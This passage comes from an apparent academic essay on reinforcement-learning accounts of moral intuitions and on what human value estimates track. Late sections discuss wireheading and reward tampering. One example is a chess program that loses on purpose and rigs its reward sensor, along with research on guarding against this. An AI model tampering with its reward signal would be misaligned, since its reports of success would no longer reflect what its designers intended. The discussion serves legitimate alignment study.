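All these numbers are assumptions. Any negative stored value would count against pushing, and the death count favors pushing as long as five deaths are worse than one, but the total depends on the sizes of the values. With a stored value of −3, pushing would total −4, and the person would push. With −10, the person would still push to save 12 people. If the brain simply adds the values, a large enough benefit would outweigh any prohibition. Cushman suggests that stored action values also contribute to "sacred" values, such as the belief that selling organs is wrong whatever the benefits, but a finite penalty in a sum can't make someone ignore the benefits completely.

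Crockett converts the totals into probabilities with the formula that an actor uses to turn preferences into a policy. The values in the table give a 0.2% chance of pushing and a 98% chance of flipping the switch. A stored value of −6.2 would give a 10% chance of pushing, but this match is not evidence for the theory, because we could choose a stored value to match any percentage.

The size of the stored value also needs explaining. A learned value reflects the average result of an act, and a push on the playground usually makes someone cry, which is far less bad than a death. If both columns used the same scale, the stored value of pushing might be −0.01, too little to outweigh four lives. The theory therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that the brain gives stored values extra weight or that people learn from films in which pushing kills. Under Cushman's account, a child's own punishment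 could also feel worse than the deaths of strangers in a story, because reward measures how events feel to the learner.

Evidence from the brain is consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out others. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region EVR's operation damaged, are more willing to approve of pushing, and people who take a drug that raises serotonin are less willing. Both effects appear only when the harm is up close. The psychologist Joshua Greene's older theory, in which emotion opposes pushing and reasoning favors it, can also explain these results. Cushman objects that both sides must involve feeling as well as information, since knowing that five is more than one only moves people who care about the deaths.

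### Violence that harms nobody

If an act has a negative stored value, people should dislike performing it even when it can't do any harm. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tested this with 108 volunteers. One group performed five pretend attacks, including hitting an assistant's "shin" (a plastic pipe under his trouser leg) with a hammer, firing a replica handgun in his face and smacking a lifelike doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as slicing a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife. The experimenter emphasized that the attacks were pretend and harmless.

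The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow under stress. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Made harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

The main evidence for a stored value is that people who performed the acts reacted more strongly than people who watched them. Both groups could imagine a broken shin, so imagining the outcome does not easily explain the difference. The performers also reacted more strongly while they waited for the first act.

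Some details weaken this conclusion. The researchers had to leave out the physical measurements of 33 people, and performers and watchers reported equally bad moods afterward. People who reacted more strongly were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32), but the correlation was strongest among those who only watched. The groups had about 25 people each, so this difference may be due to chance. In a separate study of 51 people, the physical response to counting backward in sevens predicted disapproval of pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat about equally well (−0.31). The link may therefore partly reflect how strongly people react to any kind of stress.

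Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used questionnaires to separate dislike of acts from dislike of outcomes. They asked how upset people would feel about things such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play or seeing a football player break a leg. Dislike of the acts predicted opposition to sacrificing one person for several, even when people answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Dislike of the outcomes predicted it weakly or not at all. *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) argues that people's own aversion to performing an act influences how they judge others who perform it. But people who care strongly about rules against violence might both dislike the pretend stabbing and condemn real harm, which would produce the same correlation.

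### Learning to spare a stranger from shocks

Unlike these studies, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) observed people as they learned values. Participants learned to avoid electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. The analysis covered 272 choices from each of 36 people.

In each trial, a person first chose one of two images. Each image led to its usual colored zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30%. The person then chose between two pictures in the zone they reached and learned whether the choice had caused a shock.

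Suppose a person picks image 1, which usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and causes a shock. A model-free learner lowers the value of image 1 and tends to switch to image 2. A planner knows that image 2 usually leads to the yellow zone, so they pick image 1 again.

People did some of both. The researchers described the mixture with a weight, ω (omega):

value = ω × planned value + (1 − ω) × stored value

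The weight averaged 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger, so they relied more on stored values when someone else would suffer. The difference arose because people switched choices more often after a shock to the stranger, even when the shock had followed a rare transition.

Participants who more strongly rejected harming innocent people for a greater good also relied more on stored values when choosing for the stranger (r = 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would predict. But when participants rated how wrong 23 harmful acts were, those who learned in a more model-free way were more sensitive to how much the victim would suffer. This fits the theory less well, because if stored action values drive moral judgment, model-free learners' ratings should have depended mainly on how unpleasant each act would feel to perform. Lockwood and colleagues note that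 model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which might explain the result. These were exploratory analyses of a small group.

People may also make less effort for strangers. Lockwood and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people took as long to decide for the stranger as for themselves, and behaved the same way for both after a trial without a shock. They also found no reduction in planning in their main analysis. But a newer study, *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, reports less planning, as we would expect if people made less effort. In Lockwood and colleagues' experiment, people were learning which image to avoid, but the results don't show that they came to think choosing it was wrong.

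### Disliking an act without condemning it

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that aversion to an act isn't enough to explain why people condemn it. Deontological judgments are judgments that an act is wrong in itself, whatever its results. In Ayars's example, Sam visits the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam's stored value for visiting coffee shops should fall sharply, and Sam may never go to one again, but it would be strange for Sam to think that other customers were doing wrong. Similarly, the people who smacked a doll against a table presumably didn't think it was wrong to do so.

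Ayars suggests that people condemn an act when they recognize that it breaks a rule, and that aversion may strengthen the judgment. In the footbridge case, the rule would forbid intentionally harming someone, and the aversion would come from the push. In support, Ayars cites a finding that using bodily force makes a killing seem worse only if the harm is intended. If the brain stored a separate value for force and simply added it to the total, force should make unintended harm seem worse too.

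Cushman could reply in two ways. First, stored values depend on the situation as well as the act, so swinging a hammer at a nail can have a positive value and swinging it at a shin a negative one. The brain might similarly store one value for the combination of force and intended harm. Second, people might learn a value for the mental act of applying a rule. Both replies make the theory more complicated. If people already have a rule against intentional harm, we also need to explain how they acquired it. Stored values may explain only why breaking the rule feels so bad.

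### Acts people have never tried

Hardly anyone has learned the value of pushing a person off a bridge by doing it. Cushman and Crockett reply that people can also learn from watching others and from being told what happens. Experiments support this for simple fears. People who see someone else receive a shock after a signal start to sweat when they see the signal themselves. The evidence that people learn the value of actions by observation is weaker. Some brain studies found a prediction error when people watched others receive rewards, but it was smaller than for their own rewards. Other studies did not find it in the brain region that links actions with rewards.

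Crockett also suggests that the brain can practice offline. It can use its model of the world to imagine an act and its result, then update the stored value as though the act had happened. That raises a difficulty: if imagination can create a stored value, imagining the footbridge case should weaken it. The update rule gives a partial answer. With a step size of 0.1, imagining that a push leads to one death changes the stored value from −10 to only

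−10 + 0.1 × (−1 + 10) = −9.1

In the worked example, it would take 11 such updates to raise the value above −4 and make pushing the better choice. The theory therefore predicts that people who repeatedly imagine pushing the man and saving the workers will become more willing to push, which researchers could test.

Some aversions probably don't come from this kind of learning. Cushman accepts that the aversion to sibling incest has an innate basis, partly because it depends on whether people grew up together, and limits the theory to some moral norms.

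### People with different histories

If moral intuitions come from past results, people with different pasts should have different intuitions, but Ayars doubts that they do. Even three-year-olds condemn pushing the man, and people of different cultures, religions and levels of education mostly agree. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so if the theory were right, Ayars would expect them to learn a stronger aversion to it. But in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several.

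Ayars considers the reply that a little experience, which nearly every child gets, may be enough. The update rule supports this, because a value estimate depends more on the average result of an act than on how often someone has tried it. If every push results in −10 and the step size is 0.1, the stored value is −6.5 after 10 pushes, −9.6 after 30 and −10.0 after 100. Children with very different amounts of experience could therefore end up with similar value estimates. A better test would compare children who usually got into trouble for pushing with children who usually got what they wanted by pushing.

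Cushman also predicted that people would condemn typical ways of harming someone more than unusual ones, such as pushing the man with one's buttocks. Ayars cites a study in which people condemned pushing him with a long pole as much as pushing him by hand. Cushman can reply that the stored value covers any way of pushing a person, since a learned value can generalize to new cases. But unless the theory specifies in advance which acts count as similar, either result would fit it.

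### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Crockett describes a case in which flipping a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a man in front of a trolley. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing, although both acts involve flipping a switch and kill one man. In the trapdoor case, harming the man is the means of saving five other people because his body stops the trolley, whereas on the side track his death is a side effect.

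Cushman proposes that people also store values for mental acts, such as adopting a goal. Adopting the goal "harm a person" has usually led to bad results, while adopting the goal "divert a train" has not. Ayars replies that we should instead ask whether harm people intend has led to worse results than harm they merely foresee, because anyone who diverts the train knows it will kill a man. The victim suffers equally in both cases, and parents don't usually excuse a child who knocks everything off a shelf to reach a toy. Cushman could reply that stored values attach only to goals, but Ayars finds little evidence for this. In the main experiment on the subject, the result people aimed for was also the one they foresaw.

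Crockett offers another explanation, called pruning, in which people thinking through a plan give less weight to a bad outcome and everything that follows from it. Suppose saving five people is worth +5, killing one is worth −1, doing nothing is worth 0, and pruning halves the weight. The value of killing one to save five then drops from +4 to +2, which is still higher than the value of doing nothing.

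| Case | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Side track | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Trapdoor | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2 |

On the side track, the rescue doesn't depend on the man's death, so it keeps its full weight. In the trapdoor case, the rescue follows from his death, so pruning reduces the weight of both. This explains why the trapdoor seems worse, but not why anyone would forbid using it. Even if pruning removed both outcomes entirely, the plan would be worth 0, the same as doing nothing. Crockett also proposes an innate tendency to hold back when something bad might happen, which could lead people to reject the plan. Neither pruning nor this tendency is a stored action value, so if Crockett is right, part of the intuition comes from something other than stored action values.

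The theory also has to account for other effects of context. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews when a wrongdoer's intentions, beliefs and desires affect moral judgment. A stored value could reflect these only if the brain's representation of the situation included a guess about what the wrongdoer was thinking. Rewording a dilemma can also change people's judgments without changing anything they have learned. Crockett's account can explain some changes in judgment that occur without new learning, because stress, for example, makes people rely less on planning and more on stored values.

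### Railton's case for intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton has a higher opinion of intuition. His paper *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) argues that the brain's emotional system learns flexibly and that its intuitions can reflect many features of a situation. One of his examples is an imaginary defense lawyer who has presented strong evidence but senses that the jury is unmoved. The lawyer drops a habitual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. The lawyer's intuition draws on a detailed sense of the situation, built up over years in court, whereas a fixed value for a familiar act would have favored the old style.

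Railton also defends people who condemn a brother and sister for having sex once, in a story where they use contraception and come to no harm. Many people call this wrong but can't explain why. Cushman would say they judge the act first and then look for a harm to justify the judgment. Railton argues that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship. Suppose such a choice has a 90% chance of a small benefit, worth 1, and a 10% chance of a disaster, worth −100. Its expected value is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so it is a bad choice even when it turns out well.

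A similar defense of refusing to push the man off the footbridge is that a person might sensibly doubt his body would stop the trolley. If the chance that it would is p, pushing leads to an average of 1 + 5(1 − p) deaths. That is fewer than five whenever p is above 20%, so only serious doubt would justify refusing. The same doubt applies to the trapdoor, where the man's body also has to stop the trolley, but people are much less willing to push him than to drop him. Their intuition seems to respond to the push itself, as Cushman and Crockett propose.

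### When to trust an intuition

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts much of Railton's account of how people learn intuitions but is less optimistic about relying on them. Greene once suspected that the horror people feel at pushing a man off a footbridge to save five workers was mostly innate, but Cushman and Crockett increasingly persuaded him that learning plays the larger part. A flexible learning process can still produce a rigid response. People can overrule their horror, but they can't make it go away by remembering the five workers.

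Greene argues that a good intuition requires good data and good training. Good data means experience of cases like the one at hand. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba. By this standard, people should trust their dislike of pushing others in ordinary life, where pushing usually hurts someone and helps nobody. In the footbridge case, pushing one person saves several others, so past experience is a poor guide. Greene thinks many of the unusual cases philosophers invent have this problem.

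Moral intuitions are well trained when the feedback behind them matches the values the person wants to act on. Greene expects this training to work fairly well for cooperation within a group, where people share many values. In a dispute between groups, each side may have learned its intuitions from the approval and anger of its own members. Both sides can then feel certain, and more experience of the same kind would only make them more certain.

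Railton's view implies that people should take a strong intuition seriously even when they can't explain it, especially in a field where they have long experience and clear feedback. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies that philosophers still need to give reasons for trusting a particular intuition, however sophisticated the process that produced it. If Ayars is right that condemnation depends on a rule, we also need to know whether the rule is justified, which we can't tell from the person's history of reward and punishment.

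When an intuition is unreliable, Greene recommends reasoning from explicit goals and the likely effects of each action. This works only if the person can predict those effects reasonably well. Crockett points out that rules can keep people out of trouble when outcomes are uncertain, and Cushman sees stored values as an efficient summary of what has usually worked.

The absence of an intuition can mislead people too. Cushman and colleagues give the examples of signing a torture order and pressing the button that releases a bomb. Both acts do terrible harm, but people make the same movements every day without hurting anyone.

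## What human evaluations are estimates of

If the horror people feel at pushing a man off a bridge is a value estimate, we can't judge its accuracy until we know what it estimates. The agent in the corridor estimates future reward. Its designer chose the reward of 1 at the goal both to correct those estimates and to define success, since the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

Nobody gives people a numerical reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that the taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain through the senses, like everything else, so the brain has to work out how rewarding they are. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, adds that reward's two jobs, correcting estimates and measuring success, make conflicting demands. A signal that corrects estimates should be simple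 enough for the brain to produce innately, but a measure of success should cover what people want for its own sake, such as knowing the truth or seeing their children do well.

### Reward as an innate signal

According to nativism, reward in people is a signal triggered innately by things such as high-calorie food, sex and injury. Everything else gets its value by predicting these things. A mouse that hears a sound before it gets cheese comes to value the sound, and people value a $20 bill for what it can buy. On this view, human evaluations would estimate how much of the innate signal is still to come.

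This fits TD learning well because the source of reward is stable and nobody has to learn what counts as reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes biological theories that derive the reward signal from the body's need to keep its essential variables within safe limits.

One objection to nativism is that it seems to reduce science and love to mere means of getting more of the reward signal. Nativists can reply that innate rewards include more than food and sex. Byrnes, for example, includes social drives. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, suggests that people also gain new sources of reward through attachment. A child who innately enjoys athletic displays and the company of family and friends becomes attached to a football team, the Detroit Lions, and from then on the team itself is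 a source of reward.

If the fan had learned to value the Lions only as a predictor of good company, the fan's interest should fade once friends and family stopped watching, whereas a fan attached to the team would go on caring. With a step size of 0.1, a learned value falls to 12% of its original size after 20 games without reward.

The second objection concerns wireheading, which means stimulating the reward signal directly instead of obtaining what normally causes it. If success is the signal itself, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. De Font-Reaulx points out that people see this kind of behavior, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can resist it.

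Nativists can answer with Byrnes's example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because its learned value is low, whatever innate signal the drug would bring. This explains the refusal, but if evaluations are estimates of the innate signal, and the drug would produce more of it over a lifetime, then refusing is a mistake. A nativist must accept this, show that later suffering would outweigh the rush, or give up the claim that the signal defines success.

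### Reward as progress toward a goal

On the goal-based view, people's own goals determine what is rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield start from the way the body regulates hunger and thirst. The brain represents a person's current state and a desired state, called a setpoint, and reward is the reduction in the distance between them:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. The straight-line distance to the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Water is more rewarding because the person needs it more. For someone already at the setpoint, another unit of water would give a reward of −1.

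Under this formula, undiscounted rewards along any path add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so people gain nothing by making themselves hungry in order to enjoy a meal.

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn further setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer can choose whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for her exams, without comparing every possible future. Similarly, taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days.

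In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This is weak evidence for setpoints because correcting the imbalance also earned people money.

The view avoids reductionism, since a parent whose goal is a child's happiness finds that happiness rewarding in itself. But Juechems and Summerfield accept that it doesn't explain everything. For example, hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, and people eat dessert when full.

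De Font-Reaulx also doubts that sophisticated goals can play the same role as calories. A brain can detect sugar with a simple sensor, but it has no sensor for a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes a partial answer. Working memory holds a rule for which outcomes count as success, so a person can immediately treat even a novel, abstract outcome as rewarding. The brain can later move a simplified version of the rule into long-term memory, freeing working memory to help with learning. This could explain how people pursue a goal they have just been given, but it doesn't explain why they would choose that goal.

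### Where goals come from

A student who wants to be a lawyer must have acquired that goal somehow. On this view, she could have learned that it was a good goal only by making progress toward another goal, which raises the same question about where that goal came from, and so on. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their account becomes circular here. They suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals, that friends and advertising also have an influence, and that the choice is partly arbitrary.

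Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a way to stop the regress. An agent could choose goals by how much better than expected it will do at them. Gershman calls this the expected prediction error:

U = V − V̂

V is the true value of pursuing the goal, V̂ is the agent's current estimate, and U is the difference between them. Suppose a child can already walk to the kitchen and knows it, so V and V̂ are both 0.9 and U is 0. For jumping to the moon, both values are 0, so U is again 0. For riding a bicycle, the true value is 0.5 but the child expects only 0.2, so U is 0.3 and the child picks the bicycle. As the child's estimate approaches the true value, U falls toward 0 and another goal becomes more attractive.

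The child can't calculate U directly, because anyone who knew V would already have corrected V̂. The child would have to learn which kinds of goal tend to bring good surprises. Gershman cites evidence that people value such surprises from a gambling study in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. An agent following the rule also has little reason to deceive itself by making everything rewarding, because nothing would then be better than expected.

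But the preference for good surprises must also have an origin. If it is innate, the regress ends in something the agent did not learn, as nativists claim it must. The innate part would be a rule for choosing goals instead of a list of rewards.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own view, evidentialism, is that innate reward signals drive learning but are only evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to obtain. On this view, return is defined in terms of basic value instead of reward, so human evaluations are estimates of future basic value.

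| View | What corrects the estimates | What they are estimates of |
|---|---|---|
| Nativism | Innate signals | Future innate signals |
| Goal-based view | Progress toward acquired goals | Future progress toward those goals |
| Evidentialism | Innate signals, as well as reasoning | Future basic value |

The model for this is perception. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgment is about the tree, not the retina. Philosophers have made similar comparisons. McCormack (2023) compares the view that a desire presents something as good, much as perception would, with the view that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do.

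If reward is evidence, other evidence can change an evaluation too. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. A reward signal from pressing a button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and people could disregard it once they knew its source. Evidentialism also avoids the regress, because it holds that people change their minds about what has basic value rather than acquire new ultimate goals.

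In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value u of each step. The agent never observes θ or u. After each step it observes a signal o, whose probability depends on θ and on what happened, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent estimates a state's value by averaging the values the state would have under different settings of θ, weighting each value by how strongly the agent believes in that setting. If the agent's model is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, the estimate converges to the true value.

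An agent can also learn basic value without Bayes' rule by using the signal in place of the reward in TD(0). With a table and the usual conditions, its estimates converge to the expected return in basic value if the signal is unbiased, meaning that the signal's average after each kind of step equals the basic value of that step. Noise averages out, so if a food has a basic value of −1 and produces a signal of +1 half the time and −3 the other half, the agent eventually learns −1.

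### A food that always tastes good

Suppose the food still has a basic value of −1 but signals +1 every time. Eating it ends the episode, so nothing else affects the estimate. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.1 after one meal, 0.19 after two and 0.995 after fifty. It settles at +1, which is 2 too high. The TD error shrinks to 0, so the agent has no sign of the mistake. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mind for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar.

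Bayes' rule alone doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the food is good (+1) and a 10% chance that it is bad (−1) despite its pleasant taste. The food tastes equally pleasant either way, so eating more of it doesn't change these odds. The agent needs another source of evidence, such as a doctor who is nine times as likely to warn against the food if it is bad as if it is good.

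| Evidence | Belief that the food is bad | Estimated basic value |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of pleasant meals | 10% | +0.8 |
| Meals and one warning | 50% | 0 |
| Meals and two independent warnings | 90% | −0.8 |

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general result about this problem. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, they consider a mirror-image world where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, but errors in the signal make the observed rewards the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true total of 7 over ten steps in one, it earns 3 in the other. Without some assumption about how signals can go wrong, no agent can do well in both. They also show that trusted states, where the signal is known to be right, or evidence about a state from outside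 that state can sometimes solve the problem.

This also makes evidentialism harder to apply to people. A doctor can tell someone that a food damages the heart, but this is evidence of low basic value only if that person already takes health to be good. The mind needs some starting assumptions about what counts as evidence of basic value, and experience can't supply all of them.

### What would make a value estimate accurate?

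In the example, we stipulated that the food was worth −1. De Font-Reaulx says that evidentialism doesn't require any such fact in the real world. Basic value is whatever quantity plays the right role in a person's psychology. If an imaginary man called Kurt pursued holiness all his life, we could explain everything he did even if nothing were holy. The abstract of de Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, compares value to weight, which people treat as existing independently of them.

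This explains what people are trying to do, but not whether they could succeed. The convergence result assumes that θ has a true setting. If Kurt's θ has no true setting, his estimates may stabilize, but there is no fact that would make them correct.

Human evaluations may be estimates of adaptive value, which Carruthers thinks pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent. Biologists could then check someone's evaluation of a thing by measuring how that thing affects survival and reproduction. But this would be a new form of reductionism, in which someone who flourishes in a childless life devoted to music might be badly wrong about what is valuable.

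*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) also proposes that people treat reward as evidence about their own values. It cites remarks such as "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", which sound like corrected beliefs. In its main example, a person enjoys a Mexican dish called escamoles, then feels disgusted on learning that it is ant larvae. On reflection, the person decides that an automatic aversion to insects caused the disgust and partly disregards it.

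Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a new food is bad, and would feel disgust 90% of the time if it were bad and 10% of the time if it were good. Feeling disgust should raise the estimate from 20% to 69%. But if the food is an insect and the person would feel disgust 90% of the time whether or not it was bad, the estimate should stay at 20%.

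*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, argues that these beliefs are about a person's values, meaning whatever consistent valuation best summarizes that person's reward signals. Readers can similarly learn new facts about Harry Potter, although he doesn't exist, because the books describe him consistently. If a drug suddenly produces a rush, the simplest explanation is that the drug is interfering with the signals, just as half a television screen turning blue suggests a broken television. When aging or pregnancy changes the signals for a long time, the simplest explanation is that the person's values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell accept that reward signals might have no such simple summary, in which case people would have no values in this sense.

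The two proposals differ on the food that always tastes good. In de Font-Reaulx's model, it can be worth −1 forever. For Wentworth and Lorell, a signal is misleading only if it doesn't fit the pattern of the others, so if nothing else in the person's reward signals counts against the food, it really is good by that person's values.

### When treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent wireheading

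Wentworth and Lorell credit Everitt and Hutter with an idealized version of their own model, called value reinforcement learning. The agent uses reward to learn a hidden utility function and tries to maximize that function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proves that this design doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with reward, because the agent can tamper with its evidence about the utility function instead.

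Suppose a chess program assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to it being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of +1. That reward in a lost position fits only the second possibility, so the program would become certain that losing is worth +1. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. In general, the expected utility after any reward r is r, so the program makes the same choices as one that maximizes reward.

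Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions whose predicted rewards match the program's current beliefs about utility. The program predicts that the rigged sensor will certainly report +1, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth +1, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected utility of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the program stays in the neutral position.

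De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't wirehead, since it would be creating misleading evidence on purpose. The argument holds only if the agent gives less weight to a signal it knows it has rigged. The chess program correctly predicted what the rigged sensor would report, but still treated the report as genuine evidence about utility. An agent that uses the TD rule also treats every signal as genuine, so it would learn a high value for the button after pressing it by accident. Evidentialism therefore explains why people resist wireheading only if people also consider where their rewards come from.

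### Values in how people divide up their options

All these views place human values in what people want or in the signals they learn from. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that values also lie in how people divide the world into states and options. A hypothetical woman, Masha, grew up keeping Jewish dietary law and is now an atheist. She no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy is wrong, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Meat or dairy?" If she asked "Spicy or mild?" instead, she might eat something different.

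Aronowitz argues that such divisions carry information about values that a person's current rewards don't contain, and that they have understandable causes, such as upbringing and language. Redrawing them every time the person's goals changed would take the brain a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and could resolve this by changing either her planning habits or her stated values.

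*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that the dependence also goes in the other direction. What counts as a state for an animal or person depends on the goals they are pursuing at the time, so they have no true list of states to start from.

A supporter of the simpler views can reply that a poor division is a source of error, not a further set of values. Sharing one weight between squares B and C in the corridor made their estimates wrong, but it didn't give the agent a new aim. If Masha drops the question without regret once someone points out her habit, it was probably left over from her old life. If she feels she is losing something, Aronowitz's description fits her better.

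### Can learning change what counts as success?

Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can revise its own reward function, because that function is the standard for what counts as improvement in learning. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but never knowingly and competently. If people are agents of this kind, Sripada concludes, they are not truly responsible for acting on a bad reward function.

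Gershman in effect adds a second reward function to choose the first, but the same problem then applies to the second function, which is fixed. Sripada also considers a comparison with Bayesian learning, where people who start with different beliefs can converge on the truth. Sripada argues that the comparison fails because beliefs correspond to learned values, while the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which no evidence changes.

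Evidentialists can accept that the target is fixed and still say that people learn what meets it. Someone who has always enjoyed cruelty could discover that it is bad, which would look from outside like a new reward function. But this depends on how the mind interprets its signals. If two people enjoy the same sweet foods, but one's mind treats enjoyment as a sign of good and the other's treats it as a sign of bad, their estimates will move further apart as they eat more of the same meals. Evidentialism allows people to change their minds more than Sripada's picture does, but some part of the process still has to be fixed in advance.

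### Experiments that could separate the views

The person values the donut less without tasting anything new, which seems to support evidentialism, but nativism can explain it too if people plan. The person learns from the label to expect weight gain or embarrassment later, and these already have negative values. In a comment on the Harry Potter essay, Byrnes gives a similar explanation of why some people disown the pleasure of a drug. They find the thought of themselves taking it unappealing, perhaps for social reasons, and so regard the urge as an intrusion. Other people just say they like the drug.

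A better experiment would use a misleading pleasure with no bad consequences. Suppose volunteers learn to like a harmless drink, then find out that it tasted sweet only because of a tablet. The experimenter tells some of them that they will get the tablet every time they have the drink, and others that they will never get the tablet again.

| | No more tablets | A tablet every time |
|---|---|---|
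| Nativism | The drink loses value | The drink keeps its value |
| Evidentialism | The drink loses value | The drink loses value, unless sweetness itself has basic value |

Only the second group's results can distinguish the views, because the innate signal those volunteers can expect is the same as before. The experimenter should measure what the volunteers choose instead of asking how pleasant the drink is, since de Font-Reaulx holds that pleasure and reward signals are different. The exception in the table is a weakness of evidentialism, because a supporter who didn't say in advance whether sweetness has basic value could explain either result.

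Testing the goal-based view requires a different experiment, because nativism and evidentialism agree that the teaching signals are innate. The experimenter could ask people to make a meaningless symbol appear, without paying or praising them, and see whether its appearance produces the same learning signals in the brain as juice does. If it did from the first trial, the innate rewards would have to include something like completing a task. If that covers any task a person adopts, nativism and the goal-based view would be hard to tell apart. Nativists would therefore need to list the innate rewards before the experiment.
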